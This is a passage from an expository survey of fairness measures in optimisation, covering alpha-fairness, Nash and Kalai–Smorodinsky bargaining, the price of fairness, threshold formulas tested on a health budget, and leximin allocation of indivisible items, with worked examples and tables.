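- Irrelevance of partition: if the operator splits the users into two groups, f for everyone follows from the fairness within each group and the groups' totals, and the choice of groups makes no difference.
- Monotonicity: with two users, f rises as their shares become more equal.

The last axiom is the strict transfer principle for two users, not monotonicity in the sense of the earlier sections, which concerns gains and losses. The partition axiom extends it to any number of users, because the operator can treat the giver and receiver as one group. Their combined total stays the same and the fairness within their group rises, so f rises for the whole allocation. The measures pass the transfer test because the axioms build it in, so someone who doubts the principle gains no new reason to accept it.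 The partition axiom also excludes the Gini coefficient, in which the effect of a transfer depends on how many people rank between the giver and receiver.

The axioms lead to a family of measures that includes entropy and Jain's index, a common measure of equality in networking. For α between 0 and 1, one member of the family is

f = (Σ pᵢ^(1−α))^(1/α),

where pᵢ is user i's share of the total rate S. Maximising alpha-fair welfare is then the same as maximising ln S + [α/(1 − α)] ln f, which separates efficiency from fairness. At α = 0.5 the operator in effect maximises S × f. In the two-link network this is 2 × 2 = 4 under the sum, 1.8 × 2.78 = 5 at the alpha-fair rates and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 under maximin.

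Lan and colleagues also prove that α/(1 − α) is the largest weight on fairness that never makes the operator reject a gain for one user when no other user loses. Doubling this weight at α = 0.5 changes the score to S × f². If a hundred flows have a rate of 1 and another has a rate of 100, raising that last rate to 144 lowers this score from about 732,000 to 645,000. Ogryczak's limits on the weight of inequality in siting serve the same purpose.

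This result helps an operator who wants to give fairness as much weight as possible without wasting capacity. It does not identify the right α, because changing α changes both the measure f and the weight.

### Equal scores for very unequal distributions

Passing the transfer test does not limit how unequal a distribution can be. Chen and Hooker object that alpha-fairness can give perfect equality the same score as extreme inequality. At α = 1, (4, 4) scores the same as (1, 16) or (0.1, 160) because the product is 16 each time. The transfer principle does not rank these pairs because their totals differ. When the total is fixed at 8, α = 1 ranks (4, 4) first, but when the total can vary, a large enough gain to one user can make up for pushing the other arbitrarily close to zero.

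Chen and Hooker find this anomaly for every α of 1 or more, but not for α below 1. In the table, the second and third columns describe the pairs that tie with (4, 4). The last column concerns a different problem, in which two users share a fixed capacity and one needs 100 times as much capacity per unit of utility. The other user then ends up with 100^(1/α) times as much utility.

| α | Poorer user's lowest level in a tie | Richer user's highest level in a tie | Ratio of utilities when one user costs 100 times as much |
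|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 1 | just above 0 | no limit | 100 |
| 2 | just above 2 | no limit | 10 |
| 10 | just above 3.7 | no limit | 1.6 |
| Maximin | 4 | no limit | 1 |

Choosing α = 0.5 avoids the anomaly and puts a ceiling on the richer user's level, but it makes (4, 4) tie with (0, 16), where the poorer user has nothing. As the last column shows, a lower α also makes the allocation the operator selects much more unequal. An α below 1 is therefore a worse choice for anyone concerned about the worse-off.

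When α is above 1, the richer user's level in a tie with an equal allocation has no upper limit, because further gains to that user count for almost nothing. The poorer user still keeps at least a fixed fraction of the equal level, so a prioritarian has little reason to object. Leximin goes further and ranks (4, 1,000) above (4, 4), as strong Pareto requires. An egalitarian who thinks the gap itself is bad has a stronger objection, which is most serious at α = 1, where the poorer user isn't guaranteed any fixed fraction of the equal level. How often an operator would face such a choice depends on how much one user can gain from the other's loss. On a link that both users share on equal terms, a loss of 3.9 for one can't produce a gain of 156 for the other.

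### The Nash rule

Bargaining theory supports α = 1 in particular. In 1950 John Nash asked what two people would agree on if each had a default utility, d₁ or d₂, to fall back on when talks fail. Four axioms lead to the outcome that maximises (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂):

- Pareto optimality: no feasible outcome is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: swapping the two people's positions swaps their utilities.
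- Affine invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one person's utility scale does not change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule did not select does not change the outcome.

When every party's default utility is zero, the Nash rule is the same as proportional fairness. Harsanyi, Ariel Rubinstein, and Ken Binmore with his colleagues later described rational bargaining procedures that lead to the same outcome, at least in the limit.

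Chen and Hooker doubt that this makes the outcome fair, partly because affine invariance arguably rules out the comparisons between people that a judgement of fairness needs. Affine invariance also undermines the transfer test. The change from (2, 8) to (3, 7) is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, but if the first person's utility is measured in units a tenth as large, the same change becomes (20, 8) to (30, 7), in which the better-off person gains. Someone who accepts the Nash rule because utilities are not comparable therefore cannot also praise it for passing the transfer test.

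Their other reason is that an unfair default can lead to an unfair agreement. Suppose two people divide 10 units. The Nash rule gives (5, 5) if the defaults are (0, 0), but (2, 8) if they are (0, 6), because each person then gains 2 over the default. Moving one unit to the poorer person would give (3, 7) and lower the product of the gains from 4 to 3. The Nash rule therefore fails even the weak transfer principle when defaults are unequal.

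### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth. Under their new axiom, if the possible outcomes change so that the first person's best outcome stays the same and the second person can get at least as much as before at every level the first might demand, the second person should not end up with less.

The Nash rule violates this axiom. If the options are (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) and all mixtures of them, the Nash rule selects (75, 75). Adding (100, 70) and its mixtures with the other options raises the most the second person can receive for any amount above 0 that the first receives. Yet the Nash rule now selects (100, 70), so the second person loses 5. It is debatable whether this is unfair. Chen and Hooker note that the axiom may be undesirable when a larger set of options lets one person gain a great deal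 while another loses little, and here the first person gains 25.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule first finds the best outcome each person could have if nobody else's utility mattered. It then gives everyone the same fraction of their own best outcome and makes that fraction as large as possible. If the defaults are not zero, it instead equalises the fraction each person gets of their possible gain over their default. With the added options, each person's best outcome is 100, and each gets 76.9.

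Suppose two users share a link with a capacity of 12, but the first user's equipment can handle at most 6. Their best possible outcomes are 6 and 12, so the rule gives them 4 and 8, which is two thirds of the best for each. Moving 2 units from the second user to the first would give them 6 each. Chen and Hooker write the rule as a social welfare function that equals total utility when everyone has the same fraction of their best outcome, and zero otherwise. Under this function, the transfer lowers the score from 12 to 0, so the rule fails the weak transfer principle. It also fails the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition, because the two kinds of transfer are the same when there are only two people.

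A defender can reply that the formula is artificial because the rule was meant to select one allocation from a set of options, not to rank all the others. The transfer principle assumes a ranking that depends only on the utility vector, but how the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule compares the same two allocations also depends on what is feasible. If the first user's equipment could handle 12, the rule would select (6, 6).

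This reply is right about the formula, but the rule still fails a fairer version of the test. A rule fails that version if it ever selects an allocation when a Pigou–Dalton transfer could lead to another feasible one that it rejects. This rule does so here, because the operator could provide (6, 6). Every alpha-fair rule with α above 0 selects (6, 6), as does maximin.

The better defence is that rates of 4 and 8 represent equal concessions, and that people's utilities can be compared only as fractions of each person's best. That may suit wage negotiations, in which an employer and a union measure their gains differently. It is unconvincing when both users measure their rates in megabits per second, because the rule then gives a user less for having worse equipment. Chen and Hooker see the same problem in medicine, where the rule could direct resources to people with colds until they reach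 the same fraction of their potential health as patients with chronic kidney failure. They add that the rule, unlike alpha-fairness, has no parameter that a planner could adjust to prevent this.

With more than two people, equal fractions can also waste resources. When two flows share one link and a third has its own, each flow could reach a rate of 1 if it were alone in the network. The first two can get only 0.5 each when they share equally, so the rule holds the third at 0.5 and leaves half of its link unused. Cao, Ding and Granot, in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, credit Haruo Imai with a version that avoids this by raising the lowest fraction first, then the second lowest, and so on, which gives the third flow a rate of 1.

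### The price of fairness

Concern about fairness can keep an efficient plan from being adopted at all. Bertsimas and colleagues give the example of American air traffic, where delays cost airlines an estimated 10 billion dollars in the year to September 2008. Researchers had proposed many schedules that would minimise the total cost, but most remained unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have lost out. To measure what a fair alternative costs, Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness as

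(highest possible total utility − total utility under the fair rule) / highest possible total utility.

In the two-link network it is 17% for proportional fairness and 25% for maximin. Their paper sets upper limits on the price for any problem with n people, provided that everyone has the same best outcome and that any mixture of two feasible utility vectors is also feasible:

- Proportional fairness: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.
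- Maximin (with ties broken as in leximin): 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

The maximin limit is exact because, for every n, some problem reaches it. The other limit is exact only when n is a square number, and Cao and colleagues found the exact limit for all other n.

| People | Proportional fairness, original limit | Proportional fairness, exact limit | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
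| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 36% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30% | 44.4% |
| 9 | 44.4% | 44.4% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 81% | 96.1% |

The two-link network reaches the exact limits for three people under both rules, so even a simple network can produce the worst case. For nine flows, the worst network for maximin has five links in a row, with one short flow on each link and four long flows that cross all five. Maximin gives every flow 0.2, for a total of 1.8, while serving only the short flows would give a total of 5.

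The price of fairness can also be zero under proportional fairness but positive under maximin. Suppose two people can each have at most 1 unit of utility, and each unit uses half the budget for the first person and the whole budget for the second. Maximin gives each person 2/3, for a total 11.1% below the maximum. Proportional fairness gives the first person 1 and the second 1/2, which achieves the maximum total.

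Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extend the limits to every α. By their formula, the loss of total utility with 100 people is at most 64% at α = 0.5, 81% at α = 1 and 90% at α = 2. They also show that the lowest utility among n people can fall to n^(−1/α) of its maximin level, ignoring constant factors. With 100 people, that is about 1/100 at α = 1 and 1/10 at α = 2. Raising α from 1 to 2 therefore roughly halves the guaranteed total but increases the guaranteed minimum about tenfold.

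They suggest that managers use such limits to fix α once and apply it to all later decisions. Airlines with competing interests would be unlikely to accept a balance that changed with each day's traffic, which is a good reason to choose α in advance. But a worst-case limit is a poor guide to the typical loss, which a planner with past data can calculate directly.

The limits do not hold when mixtures of allocations are not feasible. If a planner can give one of two people 1 unit of utility or give both 0.01, maximin selects the second option and loses 98% of the total. Bertsimas and colleagues mention wireless networks with severe interference as a practical case. A planner content to equalise chances could toss a coin for the single unit, which would give each person an expected utility of 0.5 and lose none of the total.

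Unequal best outcomes also raise the price of fairness. Cao and colleagues prove that its exact limit approaches 1 − 1/n for both rules, or 75% for four people, when one person's best outcome is far greater than everyone else's. However, the rule that both groups call max-min fairness applies leximin to each person's fraction of their own best outcome. This is Imai's version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and it matches leximin on utilities only when everyone's best outcome is the same.

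The difference is large for the four patients who share a budget of 100 if the costly one gains only 0.01 units of health per unit of money. Maximin applied to health gives everyone 0.97 and loses 96% of the highest total, well above 75%. Max-min fairness in the researchers' sense gives each patient 25 units of money, as proportional fairness does, and loses only 25%. If the planner also measures health as a fraction of each patient's best outcome when computing the total, every way of spending the whole budget gives the same total. The loss from the equal division then falls from 25% to zero, although no patient's treatment has changed.

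## A health budget with a limit on sacrifice: threshold formulas

The α in alpha-fairness has no unit, so a committee setting a health budget may find it easier to agree on a limit measured in years of life. Threshold formulas combine maximin with the sum of utilities and express such a limit as a number Δ, in the same unit as utility, which determines when a planner switches between the two.

### Two proposals for two people

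The health economists Alan Williams and Richard Cookson proposed two rules of this kind in 2000. Under the first, which Chen and Hooker call a utility threshold, the planner follows maximin until it costs too much in total health:

W(u₁, u₂) = 2 × min(u₁, u₂) + Δ if the utilities differ by less than Δ, and u₁ + u₂ otherwise.

Under the second, an equity threshold, the planner follows the total until inequality grows too large:

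W(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂ if the utilities differ by less than Δ, and 2 × min(u₁, u₂) + Δ otherwise.

The doubling and the added Δ keep the score from jumping when the difference between the two people crosses Δ.

Suppose two patients share a budget of 22. The first gains 1 unit of health per unit of money and the second gains 0.1. Maximin gives each patient 2 units of health, or (2, 2), while the largest total comes from (22, 0). Under the utility threshold, (2, 2) scores 4 + Δ and (22, 0) scores 22, so the planner chooses equality only if Δ is at least 18, the total health lost by doing so. With Δ = 11, the second patient gets nothing. Under the equity threshold, the same Δ leads to (12, 1), because the planner allows a gap of at most 11. Δ therefore limits the sacrifice of total health under the utility threshold and the gap between patients under the equity threshold. Raising it favours equality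 under the first rule but a larger total under the second.

### Extending the first rule to many people

Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, extended the utility threshold to n people. (This Williams is the operations researcher H. P. Williams.) Their formula is

W(u) = (n − 1)Δ + Σ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min),

where u_min is the utility of the worst-off person. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off counts as disadvantaged, and the formula includes them at the worst-off person's level. Everyone else counts at their own level, less Δ. The constant (n − 1)Δ again prevents jumps. At Δ = 0 the formula is the sum, and when Δ is larger than any possible gap it leads to the same choices as maximin.

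An equivalent formula, easier to use by hand, adds the worst-off person's utility to everyone else's, counting each of the others as having at least u_min + Δ.

Hooker and Williams prefer Δ to a weight α on the minimum, as in Σuᵢ + α × u_min, because Δ has an intuitive meaning and α is hard to justify. They accept that choosing Δ requires judgement. They suggest showing the people affected what several values would imply in typical cases, settling on one, and then applying it to every later budget.

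The formula also avoids the anomaly in alpha-fairness where an equal allocation can score the same as one with unlimited inequality. With two people and Δ = 3, (4, 4) and (0, 11) both score 11, but no allocation with a wider gap does.

### A transfer that lowers the score

Suppose three people have utilities of (0, 2, 5) and Δ = 3. The second person is within 3 of the worst-off and so counts as 3, and the score is 0 + 3 + 5 = 8. If the third person gives 1 unit to the second, the utilities become (0, 3, 4). The second person still counts as 3, the third now counts as 4, and the score falls to 7. The change is a Pigou–Dalton transfer, so the formula fails even the weak transfer principle.

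The receiver's gain has no effect on the score because the formula counts people near the worst-off only at the worst-off person's level, plus a constant. The giver's loss counts in full, so the score falls. This cannot happen with two people, because the receiver is always the worst-off person, and raising the worst-off raises the score whenever the gap is below Δ. Özlem Karsu and Alec Morton stated in their 2015 survey of inequality-averse optimisation that the formula satisfies the Pigou–Dalton condition, but Chen and Hooker point out that this holds only for two people.

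The formula does pass the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition, which concerns transfers from a whole group at the top to a whole group at the bottom. Chen and Hooker (2020) prove this in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* by comparing gains and losses in the score. Suppose the top group gives a total of ε to the bottom ℓ people, and t people, including the worst-off, are within Δ of the worst-off.

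- The worst-off person gains ε/ℓ, and this counts t times. If t is at least ℓ, the gain in the score is at least ε.
- If t is smaller than ℓ, the receivers above the threshold count at their own levels. Their gains and the t counted gains add up to exactly ε.
- The givers lose ε between them, and the score falls by at most that much, because a loss to anyone within Δ of the worst-off does not count.

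For example, the third person in (0, 2, 5) can give half a unit to each of the others. The result, (0.5, 2.5, 4), also scores 8.

A formula that passes this condition can still lead to very unequal choices. In the earlier case, four patients share a budget of 100, and the fourth costs ten times as much to treat as the others. With Δ = 20, dividing the money equally among the first three gives (33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0) and a score of 100. Giving it all to one of them gives (100, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 140, because each of the other two ordinary patients counts as having 20 despite having nothing. For any Δ between 0 and 69, a planner who maximises the formula spends the entire budget on one of three identical patients. Above 69, which is the total health lost under maximin here, everyone gets 7.7.

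Pigou–Dalton transfers among the first three patients turn the second allocation into the first, so the transfer principle rules out this preference. The Chateauneuf–Moyes condition allows it, because those transfers leave the costly patient further behind the other two.

### Extending the second rule

Chen and Hooker extend the equity threshold in a similar way:

W(u) = nΔ + Σ min(uᵢ − Δ, u_min).

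This is the sum of everyone's utilities, each capped at u_min + Δ. The transfer from (0, 2, 5) to (0, 3, 4) now raises the score from 0 + 2 + 3 = 5 to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6.

The formula passes the weak transfer principle in general. For a fixed minimum, each person's contribution rises one for one with utility up to the ceiling and then stays constant. The contribution is therefore a concave function of utility, so a transfer cannot lower the sum. If the transfer also raises the minimum, the ceiling rises and the score can only go up. The formula fails the strict form of the principle because transfers between people who are both above the ceiling do not change the score.

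For the four patients and Δ = 20, the planner gives 23.1 units of health to each of the first three and 3.1 to the fourth, who receives 31 of the 100 units of money. Maximin would spend 77 on the fourth patient. But the formula sets no minimum on how much health each unit of money must buy. If the fourth patient gained only 0.001 per unit, the planner would still spend about 40 on that patient to produce 0.04 units of health, cutting the other three from 33.3 to about 20 each. The formula gives no value to the others' health beyond the ceiling, so any gain to the worst-off justifies taking that health away. The utility threshold with the same Δ would spend nothing on such a patient.

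### The kidney-exchange rule

Both formulas depend on only one disadvantaged person's exact position. Duncan McElfresh and John Dickerson (2018) tried to bring in leximin for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Their rule needs a priority order fixed in advance. With person 1 as the highest priority, the formula is

If no two people's utilities differ by more than Δ, the welfare function W(u) equals n × u₁, where n is the number of people and u₁ is person 1's utility. Otherwise, W(u) is the sum of everyone's utilities, plus Δ for each person whose utility is below u₁ and minus Δ for each person whose utility is above it.

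The planner first finds the allocations with the highest score. If they all have a spread of more than Δ, the planner picks the one with the largest total. Otherwise the planner maximises person 1's utility, then person 2's, and so on.

McElfresh and Dickerson describe the formula as free of jumps, but Chen and Hooker show that this is true only for two people. With three people and Δ = 3, the distribution (0, 0, 3.1) scores 0.1. Raising the second person to 0.1 puts that person above the first, so the formula subtracts another 3 and the score drops to −2.8. This violates monotonicity, because the score falls even though one person gains slightly and nobody loses.

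The rule also fails both transfer conditions. In (0.1, 0, 3.1), the third person can give 0.1 to the second, who is worst off, producing (0.1, 0.1, 3). This is both a Pigou–Dalton and a Chateauneuf–Moyes transfer. The spread falls below 3, so the first part of the formula applies and the score drops from 3.2 to 0.3. There may be good medical reasons for a fixed priority order in kidney exchanges, but they do not justify a lower score when the worst-off patient gains.

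### A sequence of formulas

Chen and Hooker avoid the fixed order by maximising several formulas in turn. The first is Hooker and Williams's, and the planner uses it only to settle the lowest utility. The k-th formula then settles the k-th lowest, with the earlier ones held fixed. Leaving out terms that are already settled, it is

(n − k + 1) × min(u₍ₖ₎, u₍₁₎ + Δ) + Σ max(0, u₍ᵢ₎ − u₍₁₎ − Δ),

where u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on are the utilities from lowest to highest, and the sum runs from the k-th person upwards. Once the next person is more than Δ above the lowest, the planner maximises the total for everyone who remains. At Δ = 0 the procedure maximises the sum, and at a very large Δ it aims for leximin.

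If the only options are (0, 2, 5) and (0, 3, 4), with Δ = 3, the first formula selects (0, 2, 5) and fixes the lowest utility at 0. The second formula gives 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 for (0, 2, 5) and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 for (0, 3, 4), so the planner chooses (0, 3, 4), the more equal allocation. Each formula in the sequence can fail the transfer principle when there are enough people, but satisfies the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition.

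The procedure as a whole can violate even that condition. An example from the same paper has Δ = 5 and three options.

| Allocation | First formula | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 8, 9) | 24 | 15 | 27 |
| (2, 3, 7, 8) | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| (1, 2, 3, 12) | 25 | 16 | 22 |

The third allocation wins the first round, which fixes the lowest utility at 1 and eliminates (2, 3, 7, 8). It also wins the second round, which fixes the next utility at 2, but it loses the third round to (1, 2, 8, 9). The planner therefore chooses (1, 2, 8, 9) over (2, 3, 7, 8), although (2, 3, 7, 8) has the same total and can be reached from (1, 2, 8, 9) by taking 1 unit from each of the two best-off people and giving 1 unit to each of the two worst-off.

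The procedure partly corrects the treatment of the four patients. If the planner fixes the costly patient at 0, the second formula gives the other three at least 20 each when Δ = 20, and 33.3 each when Δ = 50. But three patients tie at 0 in (100, 0, 0, 0), so the planner could instead fix one of the ordinary patients at 0.

### The health-budget experiments

Hooker and Williams tested their formula on a budget of £3 million for about 890 patients in 33 groups. Treating everyone would cost £4.3 million. Each group has one possible treatment, which goes to all of its patients or none of them. The treatments are pacemakers, hip replacements, heart valves, heart bypass surgery, heart and kidney transplants, and kidney dialysis. Utility is the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) a patient can expect. The costs come mostly from studies published in 1985 and 2000, and Hooker and Williams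 do not offer the results as policy advice.

Dialysis costs between £13,500 and £50,000 per QALY, and bypass surgery between about £1,100 and £12,000. But dialysis candidates can expect only 0.3 to 1.2 QALYs without treatment, while bypass candidates can expect 3.25 to 5.75. The next table compares the results with those of Chen and Hooker, who ran their sequence on the same data. It shows how many of the 12 dialysis groups receive treatment and the average QALYs per patient.

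| Δ (QALYs) | Dialysis groups, single formula | Average, single formula | Dialysis groups, sequence | Average, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.54 | 0 | 7.54 |
| 1 | 0 | 7.54 | 10 | 7.23 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 7.43 | 12 | 7.09 |
| 5.5 | 4 | 7.36 | 12 | 7.12 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.06 | 12 | 6.94 |
| 16 | 10 | 7.19 | 12 | 5.94 |

Under the single formula, most bypass surgery drops out suddenly at Δ = 5.6, apparently because its benefits stop counting. The worst-off group, dialysis candidates who would survive less than a year, can reach only 0.4 QALYs even with treatment, while every bypass patient reaches 6 after surgery. Once Δ is 5.6, bypass patients are within Δ of the worst-off with or without the operation, so operating on them adds nothing to the score. Dialysis that takes a patient from 1.2 to 9.4 QALYs still adds to it, because 9.4 is above the threshold. Hooker and Williams instead explain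 the shift towards dialysis by these patients' poor prospects without treatment, but the only dialysis patients with any extra weight are those in the very worst-off group. The same fault appears in the three-person transfer.

It also explains why the next dialysis patients to receive treatment, after the worst-off group, are those with the best prognosis. They end up furthest above the threshold. In *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) consider this result the opposite of what one should expect.

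Hooker and Williams suggest that a politically acceptable compromise may lie at a Δ between 5 and 6, where the plan is most sensitive to Δ. But much of that sensitivity comes from the point at which bypass surgery stops counting, which seems a poor reason to choose a value there.

At thresholds above Δ = 15.6, the formula gives the same score to every plan that treats the worst-off group. Treating this group costs £40,000 and raises the minimum from 0.3 to 0.4, and no other treatment can raise it further. The plan reported for these thresholds averages 7.19 QALYs, but the plan reported for thresholds from 3.4 to 4 has the same minimum and averages 7.54. Chen and Hooker say that the experiment settled ties by total health, which would have selected a plan averaging at least 7.54 QALYs.

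The sequence responds to need at a much lower Δ, with ten dialysis groups treated at Δ = 1. Its low averages at high thresholds are harder to accept. In the plan for Δ = 13 and above, nobody gets a pacemaker. Chen and Hooker say this is because untreated pacemaker patients are better off than any other untreated patients. That is true of two of the three pacemaker groups, but the third can expect only 5 QALYs without a pacemaker and 15 with one.

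On Hooker and Williams's costs, this plan also spends only £2.6 million. Another £362,500 would have paid for pacemakers for that third group of 35 patients and for all 16 kidney transplants. These treatments would have added 430 QALYs without taking anything from anyone, and leximin requires such improvements. A likely cause of the omission is the way the procedure handles ties. Kidney-transplant candidates have 1 QALY without a transplant, the same level that one dialysis group reaches with treatment. If the planner fixes the transplant candidates at that level first, no later step can raise them. Chen and Hooker warn in their 2021 survey that ordinary leximin calculations must try every way of breaking such ties.

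Chen and Hooker's version with a small bonus for total health raises the average at the highest thresholds to 6.31 and still leaves enough money for the third pacemaker group. The fall from 7.54 to 5.94 therefore overstates how much the average must drop to give priority to the worse-off.

The case for looking beyond the single worst-off group is still strong. The 2021 paper also covers emergency shelters for 50 neighbourhoods, some so remote that no available site helps them much, so maximin soon has nothing left to improve. As Δ rises under the sequence, several other badly placed neighbourhoods get closer shelters, and residents of some well-placed ones travel further.

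### Rejecting the formula or rejecting the test

The next table gives the verdicts from the 2021 preprint of Chen and Hooker's survey for cases with three or more people. The journal version is Chen and Hooker (2023), *A guide to formulating fairness in an optimization model*.

| Formula | Weak transfer principle | Chateauneuf–Moyes condition |
|---|---|---|
| Utility threshold (Hooker–Williams) | fails | passes |
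| Equity threshold | passes | passes |
| Kidney-exchange rule (McElfresh–Dickerson) | fails | fails |
| Each formula in the sequence (Chen–Hooker) | fails | passes |

In their 2020 paper, Chen and Hooker doubt that the first failure matters. They argue that the transfer principle is a standard for measures of equality, and that a formula balancing fairness against total utility is not one. They add that when the well-off give something up, the best-off person should arguably give at least as much as the others, and the worst-off should gain at least as much as any other recipient. On this view, the transfer principle is too strong a test, and the Chateauneuf–Moyes condition should replace it.

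The first argument is unconvincing, because the plain sum is not a measure of equality either, and it passes the weak form. Pursuing total utility gives no reason to reject a transfer that leaves the total unchanged, and concern for the worse-off is a reason to accept it.

The second argument is stronger, because the move from (0, 2, 5) to (0, 3, 4) leaves the poorest person further behind the second. But an objection to wider gaps does not justify the formula's scores. The formula gives (0, 0, 7) a score of 10 and (0, 2, 5) a score of 8, so it treats taking everything from the second person and giving it to the richest as an improvement. That change narrows one gap and widens the other two. A person who worries about gaps might leave the pair unranked, but has no reason to rank (0, 0, 7) higher. Rejecting this formula therefore seems the better response.

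A planner can limit sacrifice and still satisfy the weak transfer principle by maximizing Σuᵢ + α × u_min, an alternative that Hooker and Williams set aside. The cent-dian, its counterpart for distances, also satisfies the principle. The weight α is easier to interpret than Hooker and Williams suggest. It is the largest fall in total utility that the planner will accept to raise the lowest utility by 1 unit. For the four patients, each unit of health for the costly patient lowers the total by 9, so the planner spends nothing on that patient if α is below 9 and gives everyone 7.7 if it is above 9. When α is below 9, every split of the money among the other three scores the same, so the planner needs a second criterion, such as leximin, to divide it equally.

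## Dividing indivisible items: when the two tests agree

The choice of fairness measure can decide who gets treated under a health budget, but it matters far less when a university allocates course places, or a housing authority allocates flats, and each person either wants an item or does not. Among the allocations that maximize total utility, every anonymous measure that satisfies the strict transfer principle selects the same ones as leximin.

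### Wanted and unwanted items

Under binary additive values, a bundle is worth the number of items in it that the person wants. Someone who wants items 1, 2 and 3 and receives 2, 3 and 4 has a utility of 2.

Binary submodular values also cover items that conflict with each other. Each extra item still adds either 0 or 1, but it never adds more to a bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it. For example, a student who wants two courses that meet at the same hour gets a utility of 1 from either course and only 1 from both. Mathematicians call such values matroid rank functions.

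Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations*, also use these values for groups, such as the ethnic groups that apply for public housing in Singapore. The value of a set of flats to a group is the largest number of its members who can each have a flat they want. This number isn't adjusted for group size, so a group of 1,000 with 50 flats counts as no worse off than a group of 60 with 50 flats.

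Some timetables do not fit the model. *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms* (Bissias, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who wants courses A, B and C, where B overlaps with the other two but A and C do not overlap. If the student has only B, adding C is worth nothing. If the student has A and B, adding C is worth 1, because the student can drop B and attend A and C. Universities that use standard time slots mostly avoid this problem, because two courses that overlap with a third then also overlap with each other.

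### Why the measures agree

Benabbou and colleagues prove the agreement for leximin, the Nash product and every anonymous, strictly concave measure. The same reasoning applies to any anonymous measure that satisfies the strict transfer principle, including the Gini coefficient.

1. If an allocation does not have the greatest possible total, some series of swaps gives one person an extra unit of utility and costs nobody anything. Every Pareto-efficient allocation therefore has the greatest total. Leximin and the Nash product both select efficient allocations, so their price of fairness is zero.
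2. Suppose one person has at least 2 more than another, and a chain of swaps connects them. The better-off person gives an item to someone else, who passes a different item on, until an item reaches the worse-off person. Everyone in between gives up one unit and gains one. The overall effect is a Pigou–Dalton transfer of 1, so every strict measure improves.
3. Each such chain lowers the sum of squared utilities by at least 2, so the planner must eventually run out of chains.
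4. When no such chain is left, the allocation is leximin. To see why with additive values, take any leximin allocation and draw an arrow for each item that has a different owner there, from its present owner to its leximin owner. The arrows form loops, which leave everyone's utility unchanged, and paths, which each move one unit from the person at the start to the person at the end. If the present allocation were worse under leximin, at least one path would start with someone who has at least 2 more than the person at its end. That path would be a chain of the kind in step 2.
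5. All leximin allocations have the same list of utilities, although different people may hold them. An anonymous measure gives them all the same score, and a chain can improve any other allocation with the greatest total.

The proof for submodular values is harder because an item a person wants may add no value to the ones they already have. *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) finds and repairs a small gap in this part of the original proof, so the theorem still holds.

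The agreement can also be described with Lorenz curves. When the curves of two income distributions cross, indices that pass the transfer test can rank them differently. With binary submodular values, an earlier result shows that some allocation always Lorenz-dominates all the others. *A General Framework for Fair Allocation under Matroid Rank Valuations* (2022) uses this result and shows that the leximin allocations are exactly the ones that do.

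### Three people and six items

Suppose Ann wants items 1, 2, 3 and 4; Ben wants 3, 4 and 5; and Cara wants 5 and 6. The planner starts by giving Ann everything she wants.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Utilities | Product | Sum of squares | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | (4, 1, 1) | 4 | 18 | 0.33 |
| After one swap | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | (3, 2, 1) | 6 | 14 | 0.22 |
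| After a chain | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | (2, 2, 2) | 8 | 12 | 0 |

Ann first gives item 4 to Ben. She now has 2 more than Cara, but Cara wants none of her items. Moving only one item, from Ann to Ben or from Ben to Cara, would just swap the two people's places in the ranking. The second step therefore combines both moves, with Ann giving item 3 to Ben and Ben giving item 5 to Cara. All the measures in the table improve at both steps.

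The process can also stop at an unequal allocation. If Ben does not want item 3, then only Ann wants items 1, 2 and 3, and no chain can improve on (3, 2, 1). Leximin, the Nash product and the Gini coefficient all rank this allocation as the best available.

If a measure passes only the weak transfer test, a chain never worsens its score, so the leximin allocations are always among its best choices, but others may tie with them. In the second version of the example, maximin ranks (4, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1) equally because the minimum is 1 in both. A measure that fails the weak test can rank the wrong allocation first. With Δ = 2, Hooker and Williams's threshold formula gives (4, 1, 1) a score of 8 and (3, 2, 1) a score of 7, so the planner would leave item 4 with Ann.

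### Layers and a faster algorithm

Several allocations can tie for best. Zhu and colleagues prove that the planner's choice among them changes any person's utility by at most 1, whether values are additive or submodular.

With additive values, they also find that people and items fall into layers. In every best allocation, the items in a layer go only to people in the same layer. In some layers, each person always receives d items. In others, each person receives d in some of the best allocations and d − 1 in the rest. In the second version of the example, Ann and items 1, 2 and 3 form one layer, and she always has 3. Ben, Cara and items 4, 5 and 6 form another. Item 5 can go to either of them, so each has 2 in one of the best allocations and 1 in the other. A planner can work out the layers from any best allocation and tell everyone the range of results that tie-breaking could give them.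 Submodular values do not have this layered structure.

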